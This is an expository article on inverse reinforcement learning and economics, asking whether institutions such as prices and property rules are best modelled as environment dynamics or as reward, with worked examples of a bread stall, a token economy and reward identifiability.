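# Modelling economic institutions as environment dynamics or as reward in inverse reinforcement learning

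## Reward, dynamics and institutions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer what an agent wants from what it does. These methods rely on a model of the world in which the agent acts. For people, that world includes both physical surroundings and what economists call institutions, the socially maintained rules and practices that govern economic action. Prices, money, contracts and property are examples. Anyone who applies IRL to people in an economy has to decide where in the model to put institutions.

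A shopper may pay for a loaf of bread because she expects to be shouted at, fined or banned from the shop if she doesn't. Or she may regard the loaf as the baker's until she has paid, and would pay even with nobody at the till. An observer who only ever sees her pay cannot tell which. A modeller can represent the property rule as part of the environment, through what happens to people who take bread (*institution as dynamics*), as part of her reward, so that she dislikes taking what belongs to someone else whatever the consequences (*institution as reward*), or as a separate rule that removes theft from the actions available to her (*institution as constraint*). All three models predict that she pays today. Their predictions differ when the shop's camera breaks, when the law changes, or when someone builds a machine to act for her using the reward that the model attributes to her.

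### The Markov decision process

IRL shares its model of choice with a branch of econometrics called dynamic discrete choice, which estimates payoffs from the sequential choices of forward-looking people. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two fields side by side and start from what they have in common, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (the shopper is hungry, in the shop, with four euros) and, in each state, a set of available actions $A(s)$ (pay, take, leave). Three more objects complete it:

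- The reward function $r(s,a)$ is a number for how much the agent wants to take action $a$ in state $s$. Economists call it the payoff or utility function.
- The dynamics $p(s'|s,a)$ are the probabilities with which action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. They depend on the present state and action only, which is what "Markov" means.
- The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one period away relative to the same reward now.

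A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists use the same word for taxes and regulations, an awkward clash in a subject that needs both.) An agent who plans ahead values an action for its immediate reward and for where it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of being in state $s'$ and acting well from then on. A perfect optimiser always picks the action with the highest $Q$, and so does the same thing every time she is in the same state. People are less regular than that. Most of the work in both fields therefore uses the softmax rule, which econometricians know as the multinomial logit, and in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

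$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. In the fully consistent version, $V$ becomes a smoothed maximum, $\sigma \log \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$, because the agent's later choices follow the same rule.

Suppose the shopper has two options, and paying is worth 2 more to her than taking. She pays 88% of the time with $\sigma = 1$, 98% with $\sigma = 0.5$, and 62% with $\sigma = 4$. For a given $\sigma$, these probabilities depend only on the difference in value. With $\sigma = 1$, she therefore pays 88% of the time whether the difference comes from a fine whose expected, discounted cost to her is 2 or from a dislike of stealing worth 2.

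Econometricians and IRL researchers disagree about what the noise in an agent's choices represents. Econometricians hold that the agent always chooses what is best for her, and that her choices look random because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. Much of the IRL literature instead gives the agent a direct preference for randomising, through an entropy term added to the reward. Rawat and Rust show that these two accounts lead to the same formula. Some Bayesian versions of IRL treat the noise as error. On the roughly one day in eight when the shopper takes the loaf, an econometrician would suppose that something unobserved made taking it the best choice, while a Bayesian of this kind would suppose that she made a mistake. The difference matters for a model of rule-following, but the 88% figure cannot show which explanation is correct.

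### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They meant it for teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

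With softmax choice, one common procedure uses two nested loops. The inner loop solves the decision process for the $Q$ values implied by a candidate reward function. The outer loop computes how probable the recorded actions would be under those values, then adjusts the reward function to make them more probable. Many reward functions usually fit equally well, so the modeller needs assumptions to choose among them. The modeller also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any behavioural model of human beings will ever be free of error.

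The dynamics get less attention than the reward, though they matter most for institutions. A modeller typically takes $p$ as known or estimates it from the data, and assumes that people's beliefs about consequences match it. If $p$ omits a consequence that affects behaviour, the fitting procedure adjusts $r$ to account for the effect. If the fine is omitted, for example, the estimated reward describes a shopper who values paying for its own sake. This is an inference from how the procedure works, and it suggests that an institution can end up in the reward without anyone choosing to put it there.

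Newer "model-free" methods learn from recorded transitions without writing down $p$. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume correct beliefs, and that predictions under changed dynamics still need an explicit model. To predict the effects of a change in law, a modeller therefore needs an explicit $p$ that can be altered to reflect it.

### Rules of the game, or patterns of behaviour

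Whether to model an institution as dynamics or as reward depends partly on what an institution is, and economists have two main answers. The more widely cited is Douglass North's definition of institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", which include laws, constitutions, informal norms and conventions. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, note that this approach treats a rule's enforcement separately from its content. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, describes North's rules as exogenous, meaning that they are fixed from outside and agents bring their preferences to them.

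None of this work is about IRL, but its ideas are easy to translate into IRL terms. Rules imposed from outside on people who have their own preferences look like dynamics. The property rule becomes a set of probabilities, such as the chance of being caught and fined a given amount.

*Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) observes that rules channel behaviour but people still deviate from them. Taking the loaf remains physically possible, so it stays in $A(s)$, and $p$ has to describe how the law is enforced rather than how it is worded. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) discusses American highways with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour, where many cars travel at between 65 and 75. The police gain little by stopping someone at 67, and drivers know this, so the effective limit settles at about 75. A modeller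 who copied the posted limit into the dynamics would get the consequences of driving at 70 wrong, and would then misread what drivers want.

The highway also shows why some economists define an institution as an equilibrium rather than a rule. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Americans drive on the right because they expect other drivers to do so and want to avoid a crash. Greif and Kingston write that what motivates people is "fundamentally the expected behavior of others, rather than the rule itself". They apply this to police and judges too, whose conduct the theory must also explain.

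This complicates the reading of institutions as dynamics. In symbols (again a translation, not something these authors write), the shopper's dynamics break down into

$$p(s'|s,a) = \sum_{b} \pi_{\text{others}}(b|s)\; T(s'|s,a,b)$$

where $b$ is what everybody else does and $T$ holds the physical consequences. Bread going stale belongs in $T$. The baker's shout and the magistrate's sentence belong in $\pi_{\text{others}}$, which is a policy, and which depends on what the baker and the magistrate want. The property rule is then dynamics from where the shopper stands and partly other people's reward from where anyone else stands. For a single shopper this does little harm, since her purchases do not change how magistrates behave and $\pi_{\text{others}}$ holds still. It does more harm if the modeller fits the same model to everyone in the town and then changes the law.

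Hindriks and Guala try to unite the two accounts, using property as their main example. Two people each decide whether to use a piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each. If both hold back, they get 1 each. The best outcomes are those in which only one uses the land, but the payoffs do not determine which one. So they use arrival order as a signal, and whoever came first uses the land. Neither gains by breaking this rule if the other follows it, and they average 1.5 each if each comes first half the time. Males of the butterfly *Pararge aegeria* behave similarly, giving way to whichever male already occupies a patch of sunlight. Hindriks and Guala do not count this as an institution because the butterflies, unlike people, cannot represent the rule or switch to a different one. They conclude that institutions are "rules in equilibrium", meaning stable patterns that the participants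 also represent to themselves as rules.

On this view the rule exists in two forms, as a regularity that an observer can record and as a prescription that each participant follows. Participants need not value the rule itself, since each player in the land game follows it because doing so is to their advantage. But people may come to care about the rule, and this could be a reason to model the institution as reward. Hindriks (2021) says his later theory explains how social norms can motivate people without sanctions. If he is right, some of the shoppers who pay at an unattended till are responding to the rule itself, and a model that includes only fines will be wrong about them.

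Ownership can also enter the model through the states. Hindriks and Guala divide a property rule into two parts: whoever first occupies the land owns it, and whoever owns it may use it. If the modeller's states include "the loaf belongs to the baker", the part that settles who owns what is already in $S$ before he writes any reward or dynamics. He still has to place the part about what follows from ownership.

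Economists still disagree about both the equilibrium account and the attempt at a unified one. Wallis (2019) grants that the equilibrium approach explains how informal norms sustain themselves, but thinks it leaves the enforcement of formal rules unexplained. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, replies to Hindriks and Guala that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them. Given this distinction, a modeller can agree with North about what a property rule is and still compute its consequences as an equilibrium.

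### A separate place for the institution

The Markov decision process has no object called "institution", which is why the question of placement arises at all. Economic theory has long had one. In mechanism design, the field that Leonid Hurwicz founded, preferences and technology are the given facts and the institution is the thing to be chosen: which rules, for people with these wants and these means of production, lead to a good outcome? Vernon Smith built experimental economics on the same separation. In *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982) he divided an economy into an environment, which holds people's preferences, endowments and technology, and an institution, which specifies the messages they may send, such as bids and offers, and how those messages turn into trades and payments. An experimenter can then hold one fixed and vary the other. (Smith's "environment"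 includes preferences. In reinforcement learning the word means everything outside the agent, so a reader who moves between the two literatures should check which is meant.)

The difference survives in current usage. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that a "model" in economics specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, while a "model" in reinforcement learning is a transition rule and a reward function. An economist who moves to IRL has to fit the four economic components into these two. Smith's institution, which turns a bid into a purchase, most naturally goes into the transition rule $p$, where nothing distinguishes it from physical facts about ovens and flour. A modeller can still keep the institution separate, and has good reason to if they expect its rules to change.

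### Why the reward has to hold up elsewhere

Much practical IRL doesn't need this care. Skalse and Abate point out that when the aim is to imitate a demonstrator, it does not fundamentally matter whether the inferred preferences are the real ones. It matters when the aim is to learn what someone actually wants, as it is in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Alignment researchers hope to give a system a learned reward and have it act well in circumstances that nobody demonstrated. Ng and Russell argued for learning rewards on similar grounds, calling the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

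A reward transfers to a new environment only if the modeller has separated it from the dynamics of the environment where it was learned. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer its reward from city traffic. If the inferred reward mixes what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city and fail on country roads.

Economists have the same need when the thing that changes is a rule. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that assessing the effect of a Tobin tax, a small levy on financial transactions, requires knowing investors' preferences for trading. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show what a cut would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated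 Danish car owners' preferences under the high tax, held them fixed, and computed the market that would result under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This method depends on modelling the tax as part of the dynamics. If the effect of the tax had been estimated as a dislike of new cars, the model would have wrongly applied that dislike when predicting the market after a tax cut.

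IRL remains a minority method for giving AI systems their rewards. Developers of language models rely more on stated preferences. People say which of two answers they prefer, and an algorithm fits a reward to their replies, commonly with a two-option softmax. Behaviour is the usual source of rewards where data on it are plentiful and comparisons would be tedious to collect, especially for road travel. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But roads are a favourable setting for IRL. Rawat and Rust remark that a study of Shanghai taxis succeeded because road networks have deterministic transitions and because the researchers wanted to match observed trips, not to predict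 behaviour under new conditions. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied a case closer to the bakery, in which readers buy serialised fiction by the episode. They inferred what readers want under the existing paywall and used that reward to predict what the same readers would do under different pricing, such as free access for those willing to wait.

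## Writing one market rule as dynamics and as reward

A market or a property rule has several parts, and a modeller can put some in the environment dynamics and others in the reward. A stall that sells bread involves at least five: a price, a limit on what the customer can spend, legal title to the loaf, enforcement against people who take it, and attitudes to trading and taking. For each part, the table lists what the model must track if the part is written as dynamics, and a reward term that could be used instead. The breakdown is a constructed illustration.

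| Part | Dynamics version | Reward term that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The state holds her cash and the posted price. Buying lowers cash by the price. | A fixed cost of 2 for buying |
| Budget limit | The state holds her cash. With too little of it, an attempt to buy fails. | A heavy penalty for buying with too little cash |
| Legal title | The state records who owns the loaf and who holds it. A sale changes both, taking only the second. Owners can resell or reclaim. | A bonus for holding what one owns |
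| Enforcement | The state records whether anyone has caught her, and any fine or ban. Taking leads there with some probability. | An immediate cost for taking, equal to the expected fine |
| Attitudes | The state holds her standing with the baker and the neighbours, which affects how they treat her later. | A dislike of taking, or a liking for fair exchange |

Some of these replacements don't reproduce the original rule accurately. A fixed cost of 2 for buying stays at 2 when the baker starts charging 3. The penalty for overspending doesn't fully prevent it, because softmax choice never gives an available action zero probability. In the example below, a shopper with no money would still buy a loaf about once in 4,000 visits under a penalty of 10.

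Legal title stays in the state under either reading, because a fine for taking other people's bread and a dislike of taking it both depend on who owns the bread. Attitudes fit most naturally in the reward, and the dynamics version models a dislike of theft as a concern for reputation. The two differ when nobody is looking, because the dislike still applies but the agent's standing with the baker falls only if he finds out.

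A small part of the market stays in the reward even when the modeller puts everything possible into the dynamics. Losing cash deters the shopper only if she values cash. In a model of her whole life, cash would be worth what she could buy with it later. A model of one visit to one stall leaves out those later purchases, so the modeller has to reward her for each euro she has left.

### The bread stall

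Here is the stall as a decision process, again with invented numbers. The shopper has three actions:

- If she buys, her cash falls by 2, and she holds and owns the loaf.
- If she takes, she holds the loaf but the baker still owns it. With probability $q$ someone catches her, and she pays a fine of 8. She has eaten the bread by then.
- If she leaves, nothing changes.

Eating the bread is worth 5 to her and each euro is worth 1. She may also dislike taking, in which case her reward falls by $d$ whenever she takes a loaf that someone else owns. All this happens in one afternoon, so discounting drops out, and the values are

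$$Q(\text{buy}) = 5 - 2 = 3, \qquad Q(\text{take}) = 5 - 8q - d, \qquad Q(\text{leave}) = 0$$

The property rule affects the dynamics through $q$ and the reward through $d$. The table compares three shoppers under softmax choice with $\sigma = 1$.

| Model | $q$ | $d$ | Takes bread now | Takes bread without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics only | 0.5 | 0 | 11.4% | 87.6% |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 2 | 11.4% | 48.8% |
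| Reward only | 0 | 4 | 11.4% | 11.4% |

With enforcement in place, all three buy on 84.4% of visits, take on 11.4% and leave with nothing on 4.2%. Their choices depend on $q$ and $d$ only through the sum $8q + d$, which is 4 in every row. Any other pair with the same sum, such as $q = 0.4$ and $d = 0.8$, would fit equally well. A cruder model with no cash, title or fines would also fit equally well if it gave a reward of 3 for buying, 1 for taking and 0 for leaving, since these rewards also include the effect of the price.

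Suppose the town now stops enforcing the rule. The modeller sets $q$ to 0 and changes nothing else, so taking is worth 5, 3 and 1 to the three shoppers respectively. The first shopper takes bread on 87.6% of visits, the second on 48.8%, and the third behaves as before. The baker could not have worked out which customers he had from any amount of data on their earlier choices.

This calculation assumes that the shopper knows enforcement has stopped, because the $q$ in her value is strictly her own estimate of the chance. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, therefore treat three things as unknown: the agent's reward, the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Switching off a camera changes the real dynamics at once, but the 87.6% appears only as customers find out.

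Economists know the same problem from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence of a preference for fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) considers six hypothetical proposers. Each has one of two utility functions (one selfish, one that also counts the other player's payoff) and one of three beliefs about which offers responders will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish but expect responders to reject anything lower. A refusal acts as a fine for unfairness, so the selfish proposer who offers half resembles the first shopper, and the fair-minded proposer resembles the third.

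### Penalties that rarely appear in the data

An observer who records fines as well as purchases has plenty of data for estimating $q$. Over 1,000 visits each shopper takes about 114 loaves, and the first pays about 57 fines, the second about 28 and the third none. But theft is common at this stall. If the fine were 18, $q$ were 0.5 and the shopper had no dislike of taking, then taking would be worth −4 and the shopper would do it about once in 1,150 visits. A thousand visits might easily include no theft and so no fine, whatever the value of $q$. A rule that deters most violations therefore leaves few records of what happens to people who break it.

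Where people do break rules, the record is often skewed. Dubner and Levitt (2004), in *What the Bagel Man Saw*, point out that we hear about only the small fraction of white-collar criminals who are caught. An observer who learns of thefts only through arrests would put $q$ at 1. Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011), in *Theft and Deterrence*, add that field studies of crime typically measure the certainty of punishment, through arrest rates or police numbers, but not its severity, because data on convictions and sentences are noisy and incomplete. They avoided this problem by letting 116 students steal real money from one another at fines and detection rates that the experimenters chose. A higher chance of detection deterred theft more when the fine was larger, as one would expect if people multiply the two, as in the $8q$ at the stall.

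IRL theorists face the same gap more generally. Demonstrations show people doing what they want to do, as Herman and colleagues note, so they provide little information about the consequences of other actions. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies a learner that has a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. If an action never appears in the records, its consequences remain unknown even with infinitely many samples. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) relies on a second dataset, from someone who behaves differently, to estimate the dynamics because the expert's own data cover too little.

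Lazzati and colleagues respond by computing two sets of rewards, one that certainly explains the behaviour and a wider one that the records cannot rule out. At a stall where everybody pays, their method would favour modelling the institution as reward (this is an inference, since their paper is not about markets). Buying is the best action whenever $8q + d$ is at least 2. A shopper with $d = 2$ or more should buy even if nobody enforces the rule, so that reward is safe to infer. A reward with $d = 0$ explains her conduct only if $q$ is at least 0.25, which compliant records can't confirm. A cautious modeller who kept only the safe rewards would conclude without evidence that she dislikes stealing.

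Seeing one person break a rule can provide evidence of a penalty that would stay hidden however many people were seen following it. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers and keep their arrows warm, which doesn't seem to improve how the arrows fly. They also carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they took 402 and used 9. An IRL system might drop these habits as useless. But ethnographers also met the one man who makes his arrows differently. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the village.

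The same paper models a group whose members punish rule-breaking voluntarily. Would-be offenders comply whenever they face a punisher, so in equilibrium no punishment happens, and members have to judge from other signs how many punishers there are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that "silly rules", such as dress codes, can help with this. These rules directly benefit nobody, but they come up often and so give people more chances to learn whether punishers are present. In simulations, groups with many silly rules that imposed little burden held together better after a false alarm about enforcement, and collapsed faster when enforcement had really declined. Similarly, how customers treat someone who jumps the queue, which happens every week, may help a modeller predict how they would treat a thief.

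### The case for starting with dynamics

When the institution is modelled in the dynamics, the reward can stay short, such as "bread is worth 5 and a euro is worth 1". The same reward can be reused at another stall with different prices and different police. Ng and Russell hoped learned rewards would be portable in this way.

An unrestricted reward can explain any behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues mention that the observer can always make an expert's behaviour optimal by assigning 0 to whatever the expert does and −1 to everything else. For the shopper, such a reward fits every visit, but it implies that she loves paying and would pay any price.

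Less extreme versions of this mistake are hard to spot from predictive accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified models in IRL, describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly 99% of the time, and a model with the right goal but small errors elsewhere may do worse. They also warn about actions that the modeller wrongly thinks are available. If the baker keeps his loaves behind locked glass and the model still lists "take" as an option, the customers will appear strongly averse to theft.

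The best field evidence for dynamics comes from parking by United Nations diplomats in New York. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) reports that the diplomats, who had immunity and could not be forced to pay fines, accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets between November 1997 and the end of 2002. In late 2002 the city began removing the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid violations, and violations fell by about 98%. At Egypt's mission, they fell from 141 a year per diplomat to about one every three years. A model that attributed the diplomats' conduct entirely to their attitudes would have predicted no change.

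### The case for starting with reward

Fisman and Miguel's data also contain the best argument for modelling the rule as reward. Before 2002, New York did not enforce parking fines against any mission, so a model with only fines predicts that all diplomats would park where they liked. In fact, Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid violations a year each, while those from Norway, Japan and Canada behaved very well. Missions from countries that did badly in surveys of corruption tended to have the worst records, though Kuwait was an exception. Some missions, including Turkey's, often parked illegally but paid the fines, which suggests that a dislike of breaking rules can apply to leaving a fine unpaid but not to parking illegally.

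The study also found that diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed, and that the rise was steepest among those from low-corruption countries. Fisman and Miguel interpret this as partial convergence towards a local norm of zero enforcement, which in the stall's terms is a fall in $d$. But taken alone, the trend could also reflect a fall in the $q$ that diplomats believed in, if they arrived with an exaggerated idea of New York's powers and gradually learned better.

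Dubner and Levitt's bagel seller, Paul F., comes closest to a real bread stall without enforcement. He left bagels and a cash box in office snack rooms around Washington and came back later for the money. Over eight years customers ate about 1.26 million bagels, and in the early 2000s they paid for 87 to 89% of the bagels they ate. The third shopper pays for 88% of her loaves. Her numbers are invented, so the match is accidental, but it does show that a motive of this size is plausible. There was still some enforcement in the offices. Those with a few dozen staff paid 3 to 5% more than those with a few hundred, and Dubner and Levitt compare this to small communities, where people know one another and shame is stronger.

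The bagel data fit badly with a fixed dislike of stealing in the stall model. If $d$ is a fixed penalty of 4 and the price of bread rises from 2 to 3, the share of eaten loaves that the shopper pays for should drop from 88% to 73%. Paul F. found that his payment rate did not change when he raised his prices. His increases may have been too small for an effect to show, or people may feel worse about stealing something more expensive, so that $d$ grows with the price. His own explanation was that honest people pay and cheats don't, whatever the price. If so, the model needs two kinds of customer instead of one who pays some of the time.

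*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, a 2026 paper on training AI systems by reward, goes further and argues that a reward cannot contain a norm at all, only a penalty to be weighed against gains. The stall example gives this a little support. If the price of bread rises to 7, the shopper with $d = 4$ and no enforcement takes a loaf without paying on 71% of visits. Someone who regarded the loaf as the baker's would go without. To represent people like that, the modeller needs either a rule that removes the action or a dislike so large that no plausible gain outweighs it.

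This evidence favours modelling fines, prices and anything else an authority can alter as dynamics by default, and adding a reward term when behaviour persists where enforcement is known to be absent. Modelling the diplomats' behaviour required both dynamics and a reward term.

### Estimating both at once

If $q$ and $d$ are both left free, the data determine only their sum, so the split between them depends on something other than the data. In many methods, it depends on the order of estimation. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a common two-stage procedure that estimates the dynamics first, holds them fixed, and then fits the reward. Any penalty that the first stage missed can only end up in the reward.

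Wei and colleagues estimate the reward and the expert's believed dynamics together. They observe that, without further constraints, the fitting procedure raises the reward of the actions the expert took and also changes the believed dynamics so that those actions lead to better outcomes. High reward then can't be distinguished from "falsely optimistic dynamics". They add a prior that favours believed dynamics which predict the recorded transitions well, and report that this helps to some extent.

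It would help less at an honest stall. The prior scores only transitions in the records, and if nobody takes bread, no value of $q$ scores better than another. When the prior is strong, the method plans against the worst plausible dynamics outside the data. That is sensible for the simulated robots on which Wei and colleagues tested it, where an untried movement may well end in a fall. Applied to shoppers, it would tend to explain honesty by imagining severe punishment. So the same compliant customers look principled under Lazzati and colleagues' safe set and frightened under this method, and in neither case is there a single observed theft behind the difference. (Both applications are inferences, not results from the papers.)

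The modeller's prior can change the prediction substantially without changing the fit to the shopper's behaviour. Suppose her choices have fixed $8q + d$ at exactly 4. Before seeing them, the modeller guessed that $q$ was about 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that $d$ was about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The guess for $q$ accounts for 0.8 of the 4. With normal priors, the most probable solution splits the remaining 3.2 between $8q$ and $d$ in proportion to their prior variances, 0.64 and 1, so the term with the larger variance receives more. This gives $q \approx 0.26$ and $d \approx 1.95$, and a prediction that she would take bread on 50% of visits without enforcement. If the modeller had been less sure about $q$, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the solution would be $q \approx 0.44$ and $d \approx 0.47$, and the prediction 81%.

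In applied work the reward is usually more flexible than the dynamics, since a modeller may fit a large neural network for $r$ while writing the dynamics by hand. The modeller may then add flexibility to the reward until the model fits well and mistake the result for what people want. Wrong assumptions about people's beliefs can cause the reverse error, where the modeller misses something people do want. Manski shows that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate the returns to schooling, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that young people don't care about the returns.

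Some methods avoid the problem by fixing either the reward or the dynamics before inferring the other. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023) takes the reward as known and infers the dynamics by requiring that actions experts take be worth more than those they never take. At the stall, if a modeller knew that $d$ was 0 and saw that a shopper always paid, he could infer that she believed $q$ was at least 0.25. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) first learns what a person believes about the dynamics from training tasks with known rewards, then uses those beliefs to infer the person's aims in new tasks. This is difficult to apply to markets because the modeller needs a training task that involves theft and must already know how much people mind it in that task.

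Manski proposes asking people directly what probabilities they have in mind, and Koşar and O'Dea describe a growing literature that adds such answers to structural models, which economists had nearly always estimated from choices alone. If a customer puts her chance of being caught at 5%, fear of the fine accounts for 0.4 of the 4, and some other motive must account for the rest. Varying the fine would also separate fear of it from other motives. A modeller with neither kind of evidence can still report the predictions at both ends of the line, which for the bread stall put theft at between 11.4% and 87.6% of visits.

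## What behaviour can and cannot settle

At the bread stall, the modeller couldn't separate fear of a fine from dislike of stealing because he didn't know the chance of being caught. If he knew that chance and every other transition probability, and had unlimited records of what people do, he could subtract the expected fine and calculate the dislike, since the example fixes the value of a euro at 1. The stall is an unusually easy case because everything happens in one afternoon. When a choice today changes the options open tomorrow, as it does with working or saving, many reward functions fit the same behaviour even if the modeller knows the dynamics perfectly.

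### More payoffs than probabilities

A constructed economy has one worker, who can carry one token at a time. Without a token, he can work, which is worth −3 to him and earns him a token, or rest, which is worth 0. With a token, he can buy bread, which is worth 10 to him and uses up the token, or hold the token, which is worth 0. His discount factor is 0.9. Under softmax choice with $\sigma = 1$, he works on 95.9% of the days when he has no token and buys on 97.9% of the days when he has one.

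A modeller who knows how tokens work still can't recover four payoffs from these two percentages. In general, $A$ actions in each of $X$ states make $A \times X$ payoffs. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only $(A-1) \times X$ independent numbers, and $X$ payoffs stay free. More data would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't add new ones. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) traces this result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and shows how the free payoffs determine all the others.

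The derivation is short. Let $F_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $r_a$, $Q_a$, $\pi_a$ and $V$ be lists with one entry for each state. With $\sigma = 1$, the model of choice comes down to two equations:

$$Q_a = r_a + \beta F_a V, \qquad V = Q_a - \ln \pi_a$$

The equation on the right is the softmax rule rearranged. Combining the two gives

$$r_a = (I - \beta F_a)V + \ln \pi_a$$

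where $I$ is the identity matrix. The data supply $F_a$ and $\pi_a$, and the modeller has assumed $\beta$, so only $V$ is missing. Now pick any action $J$ as a reference. The same equation holds for $J$, and solving it for $V$ gives $V = (I - \beta F_J)^{-1}(r_J - \ln \pi_J)$. Putting this back into the equation for $a$ yields

$$r_a = M_a r_J + b_a$$

$$M_a = (I - \beta F_a)(I - \beta F_J)^{-1}, \qquad b_a = \ln \pi_a - M_a \ln \pi_J$$

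The relation is affine, meaning it multiplies the reference payoffs by a known matrix and adds a known vector. The modeller can choose any payoffs for action $J$, and the equation then gives payoffs for every other action that reproduce the observed behaviour exactly.

For the worker, let the reference action be doing nothing, which means resting without a token and holding with one. The relation becomes

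$$\text{work} = -3 + 10\,\text{rest} - 9\,\text{hold}, \qquad \text{buy} = 10 + 10\,\text{hold} - 9\,\text{rest}$$

The constant terms, −3 and 10, are calculated from the two observed percentages before rounding. The multiplier 10 is $1/(1-0.9)$, the discounted value of receiving 1 in every period forever. If resting and holding are both worth 0, the equations give the original payoffs. If the modeller instead assumes that the worker slightly dislikes carrying a token, and sets holding to −0.5, they give 1.5 for work and 5 for bread, which means that this worker enjoys his job.

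None of this arises when the future does not affect the choice. If $\beta$ is 0, or if every action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, $M_a$ becomes the identity matrix and the relation reduces to $r_a - r_J = b_a$. Behaviour then determines the differences between the actions' payoffs, leaving only their common level unknown, which does not affect choices. This is why knowing the chance of being caught was enough in the stall example.

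### Potential shaping

The two sets of payoffs describe quite different people:

| | Work | Rest | Buy bread | Hold token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant worker | −3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Willing worker | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |

IRL theorists know the link between them as potential shaping. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for each transition to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

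Suppose having a token has a potential of 5 and having none has a potential of 0. Working leads to a token, so its reward rises by 0.9 × 5, from −3 to 1.5. Buying gives the token up, so its reward falls by 5, from 10 to 5. Holding starts and ends with a token, so its reward changes by 4.5 − 5, from 0 to −0.5. Resting involves no token, so its reward stays at 0.

Behaviour stays the same because the additions cancel along any path. A day's work followed by a loaf is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 to the reluctant worker and 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 to the willing one. Delaying the purchase by a day reduces the value to 5.1 for both. A perfect optimiser alternates between working and buying forever, which is worth $6/(1 - 0.81) = 31.58$ in both versions when it starts without a token. When it starts with one, the value is 38.42 for the reluctant worker and 33.42 for the willing worker. The gap of 5 is the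 token's potential. It lowers the willing worker's values for buying and holding equally, so the choice between them and the softmax percentages are the same in both versions.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping always preserves optimal behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) found which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged under softmax choice. These are potential shaping, a second kind of change that they call S'-redistribution, and combinations of the two.

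The economists' free payoffs and the theorists' potentials express the same freedom in different notation. In the equation $r_a = (I - \beta F_a)V + \ln \pi_a$, subtracting a potential $\Phi$ from $V$ adds $\beta F_a \Phi - \Phi$ to the payoffs, which is potential shaping averaged over next states. Each state has one potential, just as it has one free payoff. Skalse and Abate also find that $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions of the reward remain after they remove everything that can't be identified from behaviour, which matches the economists' count. In the token economy, one of the two free numbers only raises or lowers all four payoffs together. The other is the potential of having a token relative to having none, and it determines whether the worker appears to like his job.

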